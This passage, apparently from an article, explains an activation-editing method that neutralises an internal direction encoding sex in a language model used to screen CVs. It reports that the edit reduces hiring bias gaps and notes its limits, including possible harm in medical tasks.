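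Their method finds a direction in the network's internal values that distinguishes, say, male from female candidates. While the model reads a CV, the method sets the value along that direction to a neutral level, so that later layers receive less information about sex. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1, with little loss of general ability. The method can also affect clues other than names, since the network may combine several clues into the same internal signal.

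The method requires access to the network's internal values, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer to ordinary customers. The edit also resembles the erasure that Parikh and colleagues warn about, but it is safer in these hiring tests. The matched candidates have the same qualifications, so sex and race carry no information that the model should use. In a medical task, where a patient's sex can change the probability of a disease, the same edit could make the model's advice worse.
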